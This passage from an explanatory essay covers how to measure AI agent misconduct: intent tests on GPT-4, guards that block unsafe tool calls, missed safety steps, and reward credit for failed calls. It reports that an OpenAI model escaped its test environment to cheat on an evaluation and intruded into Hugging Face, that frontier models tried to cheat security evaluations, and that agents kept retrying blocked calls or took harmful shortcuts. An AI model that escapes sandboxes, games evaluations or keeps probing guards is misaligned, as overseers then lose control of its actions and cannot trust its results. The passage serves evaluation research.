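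But beliefs can't be the whole explanation. If Louis had recognised his uncle just before his nerves made him swerve, he still wouldn't have killed him intentionally. The definition gives the right answer here only because it applies to decisions, and the swerve wasn't one. It assumes the difference between deciding and merely moving, which the climber's case made puzzling. This matters less for language-model agents, because an evaluator can treat every tool call as a decision.

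Because a model's beliefs are hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test, in which the evaluator guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the test matches the definition for an agent that always picks the best policy and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

Researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put a coin in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end, so it had not been trying to get coins. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user said "banana", and kept hinting when the user said "apple".

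Another of their tests gave a misleading result. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Because GPT-4 stopped helping once the user was certain to have this knowledge, the test implies that it had been trying to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence made it clear to GPT-4 what the text was about, or made it weigh harmlessness more heavily. The test works only if the evaluator can guarantee an outcome without changing anything else, which is hard when every change is another sentence in the prompt.

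*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) avoids the difficulty by applying the same definition to an algorithm's design. An outcome counts as intended if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. Intent in this sense is easier to establish, but it reveals more about the designers than about what the model was trying to do in a particular run.

Investigators may want to know what an agent intended even when they know what happened. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion that OpenAI traced to its own models. According to *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, the model had escaped its test environment to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. The post proposes experiments to establish whether the model knew that OpenAI would object. One is to tell the model that researchers will be watching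 closely and see whether its behavior changes.

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* also reports that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations, at rates between 8% and 14%. Counting attempts makes sense here because whether cheating succeeds depends partly on how well the testers built the environment.

### How a stricter guard can make an agent look worse

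Wang and colleagues counted attempts and effects separately in a trial where agents used simulated tools to propose changes to engineering designs. A basic guard checked, for example, whether the design had changed since the agent last read it, and a full guard added engineering rules. They tested a Qwen language model and a scripted agent on 72 runs with each guard. They counted an unsafe change only if it entered the official design.

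| Agent and guard | Unsafe attempts | Blocked | Unsafe changes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, basic guard | 28 | 12 | 16 | 52 |
| Language model, full guard | 64 | 64 | 0 | 54 |
| Scripted agent, basic guard | 45 | 15 | 30 | 42 |
| Scripted agent, full guard | 45 | 45 | 0 | 69 |

If only attempts are counted, the language model's misconduct more than doubled with the full guard. The scripted agent made 45 unsafe attempts with each guard, which suggests that the counting rules were the same and that the language model was reacting to the blocks.

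The most likely reason the model made more unsafe attempts with the full guard is that it had more chances to try. With the basic guard, an unsafe change seems to have ended the run, since the 52 completed tasks, 16 unsafe changes and 4 runs handed to a person account for all 72 runs. With the full guard, the model received an explanation and could propose something else, for up to six turns. It made 37 unsafe attempts on the 24 runs with ambiguous instructions, so it must have made more than one in some of them. It also processed almost four times as much text on these runs as it did with the basic guard.

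To measure repetition directly, Sankar and colleagues gave five Qwen models 278 customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. Each model did every task without a guard, with a guard that returned only a notice that it had not run the call, and with a guard that also returned the broken rule and a hint.

| | No guard | Guard, bare refusal | Guard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that changed records | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
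| Calls stopped | – | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions refused | – | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions later done properly | – | 34 | 48 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

After a bare refusal, the models often issued the same call again. Feedback reduced the number of stopped calls by 264, but 170 of those were repeats. The effect was clearest in the largest model, where feedback cut stopped calls from 107 to 73 but the number of different actions the guard refused only fell from 59 to 58. The model repeated forbidden actions less often but tried about as many different ones, so the one-third drop in stopped calls overstates the fall in misconduct.

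Comparing the 1,702 calls that the guard stopped with the 33 that changed records without it would be just as misleading. The larger number comes from twice as many runs and includes 72 software faults, as well as calls that could never have worked. When the researchers replayed the unguarded runs, they found 312 invalid calls, such as calls to tools the agent didn't have, and none had changed any records. They also found 187 calls made too early, for example before identifying the customer, and 17 of these had changed records. The 33 is a minimum, because the replay couldn't check whether customers had agreed to a change.

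How much the guard lowers task success also depends on the message it sends the agent. Task success fell by more than chance would easily explain when the guard only refused calls, while the fall when it also gave feedback could be due to chance. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) likewise found that an agent may keep repeating blocked calls and never finish if nobody tells it what it may do instead.

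A limit on retries caps the number of attempts but creates another kind of failure. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 45 computer tasks that it could finish either safely or by a harmful shortcut. For instance, when asked to clear a user's YouTube history, it might delete the rest of the browsing history too. Another model judged each proposed action before it ran, and the run ended after three rejected proposals at the same point.

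Without the guard, Claude completed 62.2% of the tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely. With it, safe completions stayed at 62.2%, unsafe ones fell to 33.3%, and the retry limit ended the other 4.4%. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one, stopped another unsafe run, and stopped a run that had been safe without it. Its accuracy on ordinary proposals was a poor guide to how much harm it would prevent. In a separate test of single proposals, it had judged 79.9% of actions correctly, but only half of those taken from tasks with harmful shortcuts.

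Counting only the first forbidden call in each run leaves out retries and records what the agent did before the guard influenced it. Sankar and colleagues did this on another set of tasks, some of which included instructions planted by an attacker. Without a guard, 72.6% of the runs under attack contained a call that the guard would have stopped, as did 76.2% of the ordinary runs. The rate was high even in ordinary runs because the policy let agents read records but not change them, so they couldn't do an honest job such as booking a trip without breaking the policy. Even a count of first attempts therefore depends on whether the policy allows the agent to do its work.

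The fairest comparison between guards would report how many runs contained at least one forbidden proposal, how many different actions the guard refused, and how many forbidden changes took place. Repeated calls should be counted separately, because an agent that keeps trying after a refusal may eventually get past a guard that makes mistakes, as the Road Runner program did.

### Recording the wrong outcome

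Counting only what happened avoids the problem of retries, but the evaluator still has to find out what happened. In a later trial by Wang and colleagues, language-model agents used real design software and made 49 changes to official designs. The program running the trial reported no dangerous changes, and a separate checking script passed 48 of the 49.

Eighteen of the changes were to metal brackets. The design software had recorded that the mounting points on all eighteen no longer met the requirements, but the script passed seventeen of the brackets. In one bracket, the agent had moved a screw hole from 105 to 120.5 millimetres along a plate about 120 millimetres long, so the centre of the hole was off the plate. The script had used the distance a hole had moved as its distance from the edge. Another program always reported that the mounting points matched, regardless of what the design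 software had recorded.

Wang and colleagues don't treat the rate of unsafe changes in these records as reliable, because nobody measured the finished shapes independently. The records do show that "no unsafe outcomes" can simply mean that the software recorded none. In this trial, the agent's call was better evidence of the error than the official result, because it specified how far to move the hole.

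### When the agent leaves something undone

An agent can also do harm without proposing anything forbidden. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added a "Remember me" option to a backup program's login page. The option worked and passed its tests, but the agent never made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login could stay valid long after it should have ended.

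Feng and colleagues measured how often safety failures occurred in programming tasks where the agent's code worked, using another model to label the failures. With the model GLM-5.3, 56.92% of runs left out a necessary safety step, and 30.00% contained a forbidden action. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60% and 33.52%. Some runs had both faults.

A guard that checks each call can miss these failures because there is no bad call to check. In a test on 240 runs labelled by experts, the best existing model found 48.97% of the missing steps, and a model that Feng and colleagues trained for this task found 57.52%.

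Anand and colleagues make some omissions visible by treating the end of the task as an action. Their guard keeps a list of open duties, such as booking the train the user asked for. If the agent tries to finish while a duty is open, the guard blocks it and suggests what to do next. An evaluator can then count the omission as an attempt to stop too early. This works when a written manual lists the duties, but nobody had told the agent with the login page to check for expired sessions.

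### What failed calls teach a model

Developers who train an agent on its runs also have to decide how much credit each call receives. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) shows that a version of GRPO for multi-turn tasks can discourage useful calls because it scores each attempt as a whole.

Suppose a model makes two attempts at a maths problem. In one, it calls a calculator once and answers correctly. In the other, its first call fails, it retries twice, succeeding the second time, and then answers wrongly. Each call is 20 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The correct attempt takes two turns and the wrong one takes four. GRPO gives each token of the correct attempt a credit of about +1.41 and each token of the wrong one about −0.71. The tool calls receive 20 × 1.41 − 60 × 0.71, or about −14 in total. The retry that worked gets the same negative credit as each call that failed.

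The paper gives the general condition. The average credit for tool calls, spread over all the tokens in the group, is

(Mσ / N) × (tool tokens per turn in correct attempts − tool tokens per turn in wrong attempts)

where *M* is the number of turns, *N* the number of tokens and σ (sigma) the spread of the rewards. All three are positive, so the credit is negative whenever the wrong attempts contain more tool use per turn. In the example the difference is 10 − 15. Failed calls tend to cause this imbalance because models usually respond to them by calling again. Giving longer attempts more weight makes matters worse. In the experiments, it turned positive credit for tool calls negative in 73.6% of training batches.

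A Qwen model trained this way improved at first, then became less accurate than a comparison model that used no tools. It kept calling tools about as often, but a growing share of its calls failed. The paper's remedy is to check the average credit of the tool calls on each problem and, if it is negative, raise the credit of every call by the same amount to bring the average to zero. The method also compares attempts that used tools with attempts that didn't, and has the model practise calls from earlier correct attempts. Together, these changes raised average accuracy on six reasoning tests by 4.61 percentage points for a small model and 3.61 for a larger one.

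Training on the final reward could distort what the program learns from a correction in the same way. Suppose the invoice program proposes the wrong address, a guard rejects it, and the program then proposes the right one. Both proposals gain credit if the customer pays, and both lose credit if the customer has closed the account and never pays, so training can reward the wrong address or penalize the right one. To teach the program to correct its mistakes, the developers would have to credit the two proposals separately.
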